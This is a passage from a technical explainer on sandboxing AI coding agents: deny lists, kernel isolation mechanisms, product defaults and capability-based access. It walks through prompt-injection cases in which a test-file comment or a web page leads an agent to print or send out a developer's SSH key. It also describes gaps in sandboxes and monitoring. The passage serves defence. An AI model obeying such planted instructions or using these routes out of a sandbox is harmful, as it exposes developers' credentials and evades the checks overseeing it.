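The invented numbers also make the grant look better than it would be in practice, since a developer rarely knows exactly which 12 files a task will need. The developer might grant a whole project folder of 300 files, leaving open 288 that the task doesn't need. That is still far fewer than 968, and new logins saved elsewhere in the home directory don't add to it, though a password file saved inside the project folder does. Mistakes in a grant are also easier to notice than gaps in a list of forbidden files, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder favored refusing access by default.

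### Where the check happens and what happens by default

A limit enforced by the operating system does not always follow least privilege. Which part of the system makes the check is a separate choice from whether it allows or refuses things that nobody has listed.

| | Allows anything not listed | Refuses anything not listed |
|---|---|---|
| The harness checks the request | A deny rule blocks commands that begin with "git push" | A subagent can call only the tools on a short list |
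| The operating system checks the running process | A sandbox allows all reads except in listed folders | A sandbox allows writes only in the project folder |

A check by the operating system is harder to get around than one by the harness. Refusing anything not explicitly allowed reduces the harm from things nobody considered. A limit can have either advantage without the other.

A sandbox that allows all reads except in listed folders is still a deny list, even though the kernel enforces it. The kernel reliably protects every folder on the list, but the agent can read everything else its account can open. By default, Claude Code's sandbox allows reads across most of the computer but allows writes only in the working folder. Anthropic warns that the default read setting leaves files such as ~/.aws/credentials readable. A developer can change this by denying reads from the whole home directory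 and then allowing the project folder again.

A harness can also refuse by default, for example by offering a subagent only a few tools. This works well if each tool does something narrow, but a short list that includes a shell limits very little, because the agent can use the shell to start almost any program on the machine.

Keeping a credential off the machine is a stronger protection than any of the four arrangements in the table, because it doesn't depend on any rule about the credential working.

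### What deny rules do well

Deny rules are a convenient way to make exceptions to a grant. The editor may need nearly everything in the project folder but not the file that holds its passwords. Granting the folder and denying that one file is simpler than listing every other file. Under the first approach, the agent's access is G minus D, which is usually much smaller than A minus D.

NVIDIA recommends combining deny lists with limited grants. An organisation first denies access to critical files, and neither a user's settings nor an approval can override those denials. The agent may then read and write in its project folder, except for configuration files. It receives specific grants for other things it needs, and a person must approve anything else each time. Protecting the configuration files matters because they can contain the agent's own permission rules, or commands that the harness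 runs outside the sandbox.

When a harness rule forbids an action, the harness can also return a reason and suggest an alternative. When the kernel blocks access, the agent may receive only "permission denied", which could mean that the file is off limits or that someone set up the machine badly. In both examples from *Shall We Approve?*, the reason helped the agent finish the task safely. In the database example, the agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

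A sandbox that checks only the destination of a connection cannot distinguish harmless actions from destructive ones sent to the same place. The publisher needs a network connection and a login to push a branch, and the same access may also let it overwrite the project's history on the code host. A deny rule can at least block the usual command for overwriting history. Harness rules can also cover tools that run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, for example, the sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, while permission rules apply to every tool.

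### Grants that are too wide

Only a narrow grant limits an agent. The token that Cursor found at PocketOS was a kind of grant, since Railway would refuse a request without it, but it covered every project in the account. Network permissions can also be too broad. Anthropic found that allowing a connection to one approved service also allowed everything the service could do, including receiving files for someone else's account.

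Developers often widen grants to avoid interruptions. Anthropic says that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python or Node, two programs that run scripts. Such a rule names only one program, but it lets the agent do almost anything the account can do, because the agent can write its own scripts. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so the commands still go to the classifier. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

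## How does an operating system keep an agent away from files and networks?

A rule that lets an agent start Python in effect lets it access everything the account can. The kernel can instead limit what a process can access and apply the same limit to every process that process starts. Python still runs, but its scripts can't open files outside the limit.

Operating systems have several mechanisms that each block a process's access to part of the machine and leave the rest shared with other programs.

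### Separate user accounts

The oldest method is to run the agent under its own account. If the developer's home directory is closed to other accounts, the agent cannot read the files in it. It also cannot stop the developer's processes or inspect their memory. The two accounts still share the kernel, the network connection, any local service that accepts connections without a password, and every file that all accounts may read.

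The method is awkward because the new account also needs access to the project. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI dealt with this. Codex on Windows runs commands under one of two accounts it creates for the purpose, and Windows Firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. OpenAI needed the extra accounts because a firewall rule could match a user or a program, but not one particular run of Python.

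An earlier version ran commands under the developer's own account. To block network access, it set environment variables that pointed programs to a dead address. Many tools follow those variables, but any program can ignore them, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory".

The new accounts protect files from changes more than from reading. Windows makes a second check on each write, so a command can change files only in folders where OpenAI's set-up program has specifically granted it write access. The program also gives the accounts read access to the developer's profile folder, because OpenAI wants Codex to be able to read whatever the developer can.

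### Namespaces and bind mounts on Linux

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that all processes on the machine normally share. Four kinds matter for agents:

- A mount namespace has its own file tree, so a path can lead to a different file, or to nothing.
- A process namespace has its own list of processes. Programs inside it cannot see or stop programs outside.
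- A network namespace has its own network connections. A new one has no link to the outside.
- A user namespace has its own account numbers. It lets an ordinary user create the other three kinds without being root.

A bind mount makes an existing folder appear at a second place in a file tree, either writable or read-only. The Linux program bubblewrap combines bind mounts with namespaces to start a process whose file tree contains only the folders its caller lists.

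This limits access by name, because a well-known path such as ~/.aws/credentials leads nowhere inside the new file tree.

Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap on Linux. How much bubblewrap restricts a process depends on what the caller specifies. For example, if the caller mounts the whole disk read-only, the process can still read all of it. The process also makes system calls to the same kernel as every other process on the laptop, and shares the laptop's processor and memory.

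### Filters inside the kernel

Seccomp is a Linux mechanism that filters system calls. Once a process gives the kernel a short filter, the process cannot remove it, and the kernel applies it to every later system call from that process and its children. The filter can block whole kinds of request, such as attaching a debugger or creating a certain type of socket.

A seccomp filter cannot distinguish one file from another, because it receives the memory address of a file's path but not the path itself. The filter sees only the system call's number and numeric arguments. Harnesses therefore combine seccomp with another mechanism that restricts file access. Anthropic offers an optional seccomp filter for Claude Code on Linux that blocks Unix sockets, which ssh-agent and the Docker service use. The developer may have to install the filter separately.

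Landlock, another Linux mechanism, does limit access to files. *Platform Isolation*, an OpenOxide project page that examines Codex's code, describes it as a file sandbox in the kernel that needs no special privileges and has been available since Linux 5.13. A process lists the folders it will need and what it will do in each, and the kernel then blocks other attempts to read or change files. Newer versions can also limit some network connections by port number. FreeBSD's Capsicum stops a process from opening files by path, but Landlock leaves every path in place, so the process can often still learn that a forbidden file exists, though it gets "permission denied" when it tries to open it. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap does not work.

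The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and requests to other programs, and the kernel checks each operation against it. The harness writes the profile just before it starts a command, so the limits are quick to change. Wiesen notes that a similar change on Windows can mean rewriting the permissions on many files, which is slow.

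According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), Seatbelt cannot filter connections by website name. To allow one site and block another, a harness must therefore block direct connections and send all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination.

Restricting an agent's requests to other programs matters as much as restricting its access to files, because a process with almost no file permissions could otherwise use the authority of any application that accepts its messages. Claude Code's sandbox profile blocks Apple Events, the messages that one Mac application uses to control another. Anthropic warns that allowing them lets commands launch other applications outside the sandbox.

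### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container is a process or group of processes with its own namespaces and a file tree prepared in advance. It usually has a seccomp filter too, and can have limits on memory and the number of processes. A process limit would stop a faulty test from starting thousands of processes. On Linux, a container shares the host's kernel. On a Mac, developers usually run containers inside a Linux virtual machine because the containers need a Linux kernel.

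A container does not protect what the developer puts inside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes running Codex in a development container with Codex's own sandbox switched off. A malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

gVisor, which Google developed, reduces a container's contact with the real kernel. It is an ordinary program that does a kernel's work for the processes in the container. It handles most of their system calls itself and makes a smaller range of calls to the host's kernel, so many flaws in that kernel become harder to reach. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some do not run at all. Anthropic uses it on its own servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, where one of the main concerns is to keep customers apart.

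A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware supplied by a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer among several operating systems. A process that becomes root inside the virtual machine has no special power over the laptop outside. But the virtual machine still shares the laptop's physical hardware and hypervisor, and any folders and network connections the laptop passes in.

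### A sandbox for the tester

The tester has to read the project, run its tests and write temporary files. On a Linux laptop, the harness could start each of the tester's commands through bubblewrap in these steps:

1. Create new namespaces with an empty file tree. At this point the tester has no files at all, not even a shell to run.
2. Mount the system's programs and libraries read-only. Add the few device files that programs expect, and a process list that covers only this sandbox. The tester can then no longer read the publisher's environment variables through that list.
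3. Mount the project's source folder read-only, at /work.
4. Mount one empty folder as writable, at /scratch, for temporary files and test reports.
5. Leave the new network namespace unconnected.
6. Clear the environment, then set three variables: where to find programs, a home directory of /scratch, and a temporary folder of /scratch.
7. Start the test command in /work.

Suppose a comment in a test file misleads the tester's model into proposing a command that prints /home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519, the developer's private SSH key. The harness starts the command inside the sandbox, where it tries to open that path. The kernel looks for a folder called "home" at the root of the sandbox's file tree, finds none, and returns "No such file or directory".

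The kernel never reaches the key file's record, so it never checks the account against the file's permissions. Those permissions have not changed, and the process still has the developer's access rights, so the same command would have printed the key outside the sandbox.

Other attempts fail for different reasons. The short form ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 now refers to a file in /scratch, where no key exists. The environment contains no tokens, and the file tree contains no socket for ssh-agent. Trying to overwrite a source file returns "Read-only file system", and trying to reach a server returns "Network is unreachable". The harness passes these errors to the model, which may propose a script or a different tool, but those would run in the same file tree.

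Real projects need some adjustments:

- Many test runners write caches or reports into the project folder, which now fails. The developer can redirect them to /scratch, or copy the source there and run the tests on the copy.
- If the test runner itself is installed under the home directory, as often happens with Node, it needs a read-only mount of its own.
- If the project folder holds a .env file with passwords, the harness can mount an empty file over it.
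- Tests that use a database on the laptop cannot reach it, because the sandbox has its own local network address. The harness can start a test database inside the sandbox instead.

The sandbox covers only commands. If the harness also gives the tester a file-reading tool that runs outside the sandbox, the tester could use it to open the key. The developer must limit the tool separately or leave it out.

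### What read-only access protects

Read-only access protects the integrity of files, because the agent cannot change them, but not their secrecy. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to Codex's settings, "read" access lets commands read files and list folders but not create, change, rename or delete anything. It does not limit what a command does with the contents it reads.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. Without network limits, a misled agent can read secrets such as SSH keys and send them out. Network limits alone are not enough, because the agent can change a file that later runs outside the sandbox and reach the network that way.

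Data can still leave the machine when a command has no network access. The harness sends the results of commands to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers, so a secret that a command prints leaves the laptop at once. NordLayer's test engineer exposed a configuration file in this way. A web-fetching tool that runs outside the sandbox can also leak data, because a web address can contain it. The only sure way to keep a file secret from an agent and its provider is to deny the agent read access to it.

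Read access can also let an agent write. Suppose an agent has read-only access to the developer's whole home directory and can use the network. It cannot change the project's files on the laptop, but it can read the developer's SSH key, use it to log in to the code host, and push changes to the project there. The agent's authority therefore includes writing to everything the keys in that directory give write access to, even though its only file permission is to read the directory.

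In a business edition of Anthropic's desktop app, administrators can list the folders that users may attach to a session and mark some as read-only. Anthropic advises them not to list a home folder, even as read-only, because Claude could still read the SSH keys there.

An agent with a shell can overwrite a file with a one-line command, even if it has no file-editing tool. With a read-only mount, the kernel blocks the write whether it comes from an editor, a script or a build tool. An agent that only needs to read, such as one that reviews code, should therefore have either a read-only mount or no shell.

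A read-only mount stops the tester from changing the source, but the editor can still change the same files through its own writable access, even during a test run. Tests that need fixed contents should therefore run on a copy. A process can also still connect to a socket in a read-only folder and send requests through it. If the Docker service's socket is mounted read-only, the tester can still send commands to the service.

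Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has offered three modes for the folders it mounts, Anthropic reports:

- In read-only mode, the agent can open files but not change them.
- In read-write mode, it can create, change and delete them.
- In read-write-no-delete mode, it can create and change files but not delete them.

The third mode suits an agent that tidies or extends a folder of documents. It offers limited protection, because an agent with permission to change a file can normally replace everything in it. In every mode, the program that checks a path must first follow any links in it, because a link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it.

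### What current products allow by default

The table compares three products when they run on the user's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Cowork, local sessions | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | A virtual machine | Seatbelt, bubblewrap with seccomp, or separate Windows accounts |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | Folders the user has attached as writable | The working folder and temporary folders |
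| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | The attached folders | Nearly the whole computer |
| Network access for commands | The user or a classifier decides on each new site | The virtual machine filters it by policy | None |
| If the boundary cannot start or apply | Commands run without it if a required program is missing or the system is unsupported | Commands stop working | Codex refuses limits it cannot enforce |

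In all three products, the sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but not the harness's other tools. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, blocking a folder for sandboxed commands does not block it for the file-reading tool, and the list of allowed websites does not limit the web-fetching tool.

Claude Code protects some files even inside the folders where commands can write. These files include its own settings, shell start-up files and git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically.

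Reading is much less restricted. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that the defaults leave the ~/.ssh folder and cloud keys readable, and that commands inherit the harness's environment variables, including tokens. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the developer must name each file and variable. A newer setting hides the whole home directory but keeps the working folders readable.

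Claude Code sends commands' network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. The list of allowed sites starts empty. When a command first tries to reach a new site, the user decides whether to allow it, or the classifier does in auto mode. Anthropic says new sites are allowed by default in the mode that bypasses permission checks. The proxy filters by site name and does not normally decrypt traffic, so it cannot check what a command sends to an allowed site.

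When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code's model can request to run it again outside. The user approves the retry in ordinary mode, the classifier judges it in auto mode, and nobody checks it in the mode that bypasses permissions. An existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a rule that a developer wrote to avoid prompts can let a command out of the sandbox without a prompt. Anyone who relies on the sandbox as a firm limit needs both the strict setting that turns off these retries and the setting that makes Claude Code stop at start-up when the sandbox is unavailable.

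**Cowork** first ran the whole agent, including its harness, inside a virtual machine with only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder mounted, so no program outside could grant an exception. Credentials stayed in the laptop's own password store. Anthropic later moved the harness out of the virtual machine to improve reliability, but code that the agent executes still runs inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits that code. However, the harness's own file tools now depend on checks in the application.

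According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, each in a temporary sandbox that disappears when the session ends. Existing desktop installations can still run sessions in the local virtual machine. A cloud session can open files on the laptop only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. Running in the cloud keeps the agent's commands off the laptop but sends the files the agent opens to Anthropic's servers.

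Codex has three common sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit files and run commands in the working folder. In danger-full-access mode, it has no sandbox. OpenAI recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, where a developer can undo changes, and read-only for others. Workspace-write mode keeps the folder's .git directory read-only, so an ordinary git commit needs approval to run outside the sandbox.

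In Codex's workspace-write mode, commands have no network access unless the developer turns it on. They can then reach any destination, unless the developer also enables a separate proxy and lists the allowed sites. Codex may be stricter than Claude Code about environment variables. Vaughan reports that Codex rebuilds them from a short list before it starts a command, so tokens in the developer's terminal do not reach the command.

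The evidence on limiting what Codex can read is mixed. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* says that in April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its settings, contrary to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI has since documented a newer system, still in beta, that lets a developer block access to the whole disk and then allow the working folder and the paths that common tools need. This setup would closely match the tester's sandbox if the working folder were read-only instead of writable and a temporary folder were added. Duke's finding may no longer apply, but it is a good reason to test a limit before relying on it. Codex includes a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, so a developer can check whether a program can open a harmless file that should be out of reach.

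### What a sandbox saves and what it breaks

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Claude Code's permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a session that would have had 50 prompts would have 8.

Fewer prompts might keep people more attentive, though paid testers in Anthropic's study let most dangerous commands through even early in a session. The gain in safety comes from what the boundary blocks, but the 84% figure measures interruptions, not the harm prevented. That figure also comes from the staff of the company that makes the product, and their work may differ from other people's.

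The costs show up mostly as broken tools. Anthropic lists many that fail in Claude Code's sandbox:

- Docker does not work in it at all.
- On a Mac, GitHub's command-line tool and several cloud tools can fail when they check a server's identity.
- Git cannot reach a code host over SSH from inside the Mac sandbox, even if the developer has allowed the host.
- Most database programs ignore the proxy, so they cannot connect to anything.

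When a tool fails inside the sandbox, the usual remedy is to exclude it, which lets it run with the developer's full access. This affects the publisher most, because the tools that fail are the ones that use the developer's logins. Excluding all Docker commands exposes even more, since the Docker service can reach nearly every file on the machine. A narrow exclusion, such as one for a single subcommand, leaves less running outside the sandbox.

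Sandboxes can also fail to start. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has stopped ordinary programs such as bubblewrap from creating user namespaces unless an administrator adds an exception. Bubblewrap can also fail inside a container, in which case Claude Code's sandboxed commands stop with an error. If bubblewrap is not installed, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the developer has chosen the stricter setting. In Cowork's first design, the whole product became unusable if the virtual machine failed. Anthropic says that in local sessions now, the file and web tools keep working during such a failure, while shell commands return "workspace unavailable". The agent can therefore help with the problem, and its code still never runs outside the virtual machine.

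The stronger boundary of a virtual machine also makes it harder for a company to notice an attack while it is happening. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each laptop for signs of an attack, but it cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine appears from outside as a single opaque process, whatever the agent is doing in it. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

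OpenAI decided against a disposable virtual machine for Codex on Windows partly because the agent has to work on the developer's own project with the developer's own tools. The virtual machine is a separate desktop, so it would have needed its own set-up and a way to pass files in and out. It was also unavailable on the Home edition of Windows. Wiesen rejected Windows' built-in app sandbox because it suits programs that can list what they need in advance, while a coding agent may run almost any tool.

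### How far the boundary can be trusted

Accounts, namespaces, seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt and ordinary containers all depend on the laptop's kernel, so one serious flaw there could defeat several of them at once. Adding a second kernel-based limit helps if someone made a mistake in the first, but much less if the flaw is in the kernel. A virtual machine's isolation relies on the hypervisor and depends far less on the security of the kernel inside it.

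The custom code around these mechanisms may be the weaker part. In Anthropic's experience across its products, the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor held up, but a network proxy the company had written itself failed. This is one company's account of the failures it knows about. A plausible reason for the pattern is that many more attackers have tested the standard parts, and for much longer. The code that builds the list of mounts, checks website names or decides which commands run outside the sandbox therefore deserves the closest review.

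For the tester, namespaces and a short list of mounts should stop nearly everything a misled model is likely to try. A virtual machine is a better choice when the project or its packages may contain code written to attack the kernel.

| Mechanism | What it takes away | What stays shared | Where agents use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Files closed to other accounts, and control of the developer's processes | The kernel, the network unless a firewall blocks it, open local services | Codex on Windows |
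| Namespaces and bind mounts | Paths to every folder not on the list, other processes, the network | The kernel and the mounted folders | Claude Code and Codex on Linux |
| Seccomp | Chosen kinds of system call | Every file and service that the remaining calls can reach | Codex on Linux; optional in Claude Code |
| Landlock | Most file access outside listed folders | The kernel, the names of files, most network use | Fallback for Codex on Linux |
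| Seatbelt | Operations that the profile forbids | The kernel, and everything the profile allows | Claude Code and Codex on macOS |
| Container | The host's file tree, processes and, if limited, excess memory | The host's kernel and any mounted folders | Development containers |
| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | The host's kernel underneath, and any mounted folders | Code that Claude runs in claude.ai |
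| Virtual machine | The host's kernel, and all files not passed in | The hardware, the hypervisor, and the folders and connections passed in | Cowork's local sessions |

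## Why can an agent misuse access it properly holds, and what do capabilities change?

A sandbox has to leave a worker the access its job requires, and the worker can still use that access for an outsider's purposes. Programmers encountered the same problem in an ordinary compiler decades before language models.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler itself was in a system folder called SYSX. The trouble developed in these steps:

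1. Tymshare changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, and to write them to a file in SYSX called STAT.
2. To make this work, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write files in its own folder.
3. The company's billing records were in the same folder, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the file for debugging output.
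5. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
6. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and opened the file.
7. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

No permission check went wrong. The customer had the right to run the compiler, the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the output went to the file the customer had named. But the customer had no right to write to that file and supplied only its name. The write succeeded because the compiler's own licence allowed it. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because someone who lacked access got the compiler to use its access for him.

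The obvious fixes all fail. If the compiler refused file names in other folders, customers could no longer send output where they wanted it. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the folder did not have that name when the programmer wrote the code, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. A rule against BILL alone would leave the folder's other sensitive files exposed, because a deny list protects only what it names. Hardy points out that the code was correct when the programmer wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare later added the licence, and finding the problem would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

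Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler choose between the customer's rights and its own. If the compiler chose the customer's rights, the attempt to open BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and some rights had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

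Hardy prefers to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have each customer supply a capability for the output file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, so it needs no file names. A customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability for that file and so cannot supply one. Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities, so he had a commercial interest in this solution. He reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than list-based ones, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms.

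### Lists and capabilities

An access matrix is a table with a row for each program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. This one shows a possible arrangement for the team of four, with a folder where the reader saves notes on what it finds.

| | Notes folder | Source files | Test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | read, write | none | none |
| Editor | read | read, write | read |
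| Tester | none | read | write |
| Publisher | none | read | none |

Each column is an access control list, which the system keeps with the resource. The list for the source files has entries for the editor, the tester and the publisher. Linux keeps a short list of this kind for each file, recording what the file's owner, its group and everyone else may do. Each row is a set of capabilities, which the system keeps with the program. The editor's row has three, one for each resource.

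*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access control lists and capabilities behave differently in use because the permissions table they both represent leaves out how programs refer to resources and how its entries change over time. People often treat the two as equivalent because they contain the same information from that table.

With an access control list, a program refers to a resource by a name, such as a file path, and the system looks up the right to use it separately. The name can therefore come from one party and the right from another, as happened at Tymshare. A capability combines the name and the right, so whoever chooses the resource must also have the right to use it.

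Lists also need names for the programs, and someone has to keep those names up to date. That is impractical when processes start and stop every few seconds, so list-based systems usually name accounts instead. Miller and colleagues knew of none that treated each process separately. On the developer's laptop, naming accounts merges the four rows into one unless someone creates an account for each worker. In a capability system, every new process can have its own row.

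A file's owner can normally change anyone's access to it by editing its access list, while the holder of a capability can pass on only that capability, or a narrower version of it for a subagent.

Some specialists thought the paper *Capability Myths Demolished* oversold its case. In a mailing-list discussion of the same name, Gutmann (2015) objected that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. Frantz (2015) there quotes Jerry Leichter, who liked the paper but complained that it meets objections by extending the capability model. Neither remark answers the argument about names and rights, but Gutmann's is stronger as a point about adoption. In *Capsicum*, a 2010 paper on adding capabilities to the operating system FreeBSD, Watson, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities had long been used mainly in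 research systems, while Unix systems were in use everywhere.

### Four ways to get a reference

In an object-capability system, programs and resources are all objects. One object can act on another only by sending a message along a reference it holds, and it can get a reference in four ways:

- **Initial conditions.** The object has the reference when the system starts. The harness might begin with a reference to the project folder.
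- **Parenthood.** An object that creates another gets the only reference to it. When the harness starts the reader, only the harness can send the reader messages.
- **Endowment.** The creator can give the new object some of its own references. The harness could start the reader with a reference to the notes folder and nothing else.
- **Introduction.** An object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. A harness with references to the editor and the test reports could send the editor a reference to the reports.

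Knowing a resource's name is not one of the four ways to gain a reference to it. If a stranger writes the path of a password file on a web page, an object that reads the page learns the path but gains no reference to the file.

Introduction also works only along existing connections. If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, neither group can pass access to the other. Miller and colleagues use this point to rebut the claim that capabilities inevitably spread. Objects in a chain can also limit access. For example, a small program between a worker and a folder could forward requests until someone tells it to stop. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier analyses considered only the arrangement of references, and so mistakenly claimed to prove that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies.

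These rules depend on keeping references separate from ordinary data. Some systems represent a capability as a string of characters, which a program can copy into any message without the operating system detecting it. That would be a poor design for an agent, because a secret string in a language model's input can appear in its output. A safer design has the kernel or the harness hold the reference and give the model only a label, such as "notes folder", which does not give access to a stranger who learns it.

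### File descriptors and Capsicum

A Unix file descriptor, the number a process receives when it opens a file, is close to a capability. The number refers to an entry in a table that the kernel keeps for that process alone, so a process can't gain access by guessing numbers. The entry identifies the open file and records whether the process opened it for reading or writing. A process can pass descriptors to its children and send them to other processes through a socket.

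Passing the compiler an open file descriptor instead of a file name would have prevented Tymshare's loss. On a Unix system, a customer can redirect a program's output to a file. The shell opens the file with the customer's own rights before the program starts, so redirecting output to BILL fails immediately if the customer lacks the right to write to it. If the customer has that right, the compiler receives an open descriptor and never handles the file's name.

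Miller and colleagues call descriptors "nearly, but not quite" equivalent to object capabilities, because an access control list decides which processes can use the socket that carries them. Watson and colleagues add that a descriptor allows too much, since even one opened only for reading can let a process change the file's permission settings. A normal Unix process can also open other files by name, so its descriptors don't limit which files it can reach.

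Capsicum changes both of these things. A program uses it as follows:

1. While the program still has its usual access, it opens the files and folders it will need.
2. It can limit each descriptor to a chosen set of rights, from about 60 that Capsicum defines. A new descriptor made from a limited one can have the same rights or fewer, never more.
3. It makes a system call named cap_enter, which puts the process in capability mode. The kernel then refuses to let it reach things through names that the whole machine shares, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses.
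4. The process carries on with the descriptors it has, plus any that other processes send it. Its children are in capability mode too, and none of them can leave it.

A descriptor for a folder lets the process open the files inside. If descriptor 4 refers to /lib, the process can use it to open libc.so.7. It cannot open ../etc/passwd, where ".." means "go up one folder", or the full path /etc/passwd. Capsicum rejects every path that uses "..", even a harmless one, because its designers feared that two cooperating processes could move folders during the check and reach files outside the permitted folder.

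The designers tested Capsicum by changing existing programs. One was tcpdump, which displays network traffic and has a long record of security flaws. They added two lines to put it into capability mode before it began to interpret packets. This broke its lookup of network names, because the lookup code didn't open its settings file until it first needed it, and by then the program could no longer open anything by path. They fixed this by sending lookups to a separate local service. They also found that tcpdump could still read the user's key presses through the terminal, so they had to limit the rights on the terminal descriptor too.

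Larger programs took more work. The compression program gzip needed 409 extra lines, about 16% of its code, to move the risky part into a separate process. Google's Chromium browser needed about 100 lines, compared with about 22,000 for its Windows sandbox, but Google had already divided Chromium into separate processes. The designers ran these tests themselves and chose the programs.

The examples suggest that Capsicum would suit an agent's small tools with known jobs, such as one that extracts text from web pages, because such a tool can open what it needs and then enter capability mode. A shell is a much worse fit, because the test runners and package managers it starts look up files by path. Namespaces and bind mounts are therefore more practical for the tester.

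### A web page asks the reader for a file

Suppose the reader agent is investigating a bug and fetches a page whose last paragraph contains an instruction for AI systems to send /home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519, the developer's private SSH key, to a form on the same site. The agent has one tool that opens files and another that sends web requests, and its model follows the instruction.

The attack succeeds under ambient authority. The file tool reads the key under the developer's account, and the model puts the contents in a web request, which the reader's network access permits. As at Tymshare, no check fails, because the developer's account has the right to read the file the stranger named.

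Now suppose the harness runs the file tool as a separate process in capability mode, with a single descriptor for the notes folder. The same page misleads the model just as easily, but the kernel refuses both the full path and a path that uses two dots to climb out of the folder. The reader therefore never gets the key and cannot send it.

The descriptor has to limit the code that opens the files. If the file tool ran inside the harness, it would have all of the harness's access, even if the tool's description mentioned only the notes folder. The harness would then be the confused deputy.

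A bind-mount sandbox like the tester's would also stop this attack. The two methods differ more when a process needs several folders. If a sandbox contains both the notes and the source files, any request can use a path to either one. A process with two descriptors has to pick one for each request, so its programmer can make sure that a file name from a web page is only used with the descriptor for the notes.

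The stranger can still ask for something inside the notes folder. If the reader has saved a customer's confidential bug report there, its model may open the report and send it to the form, using only access that the reader properly holds.

### Two capabilities in one agent

In the attack on the bug report, the reader combines a capability to read the notes with a capability to send web requests. It needs both for its work, and neither gives it more access than the developer intended.

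Miller and colleagues accept that removing ambient authority allows a program to avoid becoming a confused deputy but does not guarantee that it will. They compare capabilities to keys. Someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens may use a key meant for another purpose. To be safe, a program has to remember why it received each capability, which requires knowing the context in which the capability arrived.

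A programmer can fix the purpose of each capability in a compiler's code. One variable holds the capability for statistics, another holds the capability for debugging output, and nothing a customer types can swap them. An agent has no such fixed link. Its model chooses a capability for each tool call based on its whole input, including any text written by a stranger. A label like "notes folder" describes what a capability reaches, but whether a use is proper depends on who asked for it.

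*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, classifies prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the use of the user's authority. It recommends separately tracking who gave authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. Capabilities handle only the first. The developer did give the reader both of its capabilities, so the theft of the bug report can be detected only if the system also records that the instruction came from a web page.

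The comparison with Hardy's compiler fits the SSH key better than it fits the bug report. Tymshare's customer typed a file name where the compiler took one, and the compiler used it as normal, but the paragraph on the page changed what the agent was trying to do. With capabilities, a file name supplied by a stranger gives no access, but a model can still follow a stranger's instructions. Capabilities reduce what a successful attack can reach, in this case from the whole home directory to one folder of notes.

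### What agent frameworks check

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and handles tool calls. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. The purpose of the June 2026 audit was to determine whether, by default, ordinary code checks the values in each tool call before the tool runs and refuses the call if the check fails.

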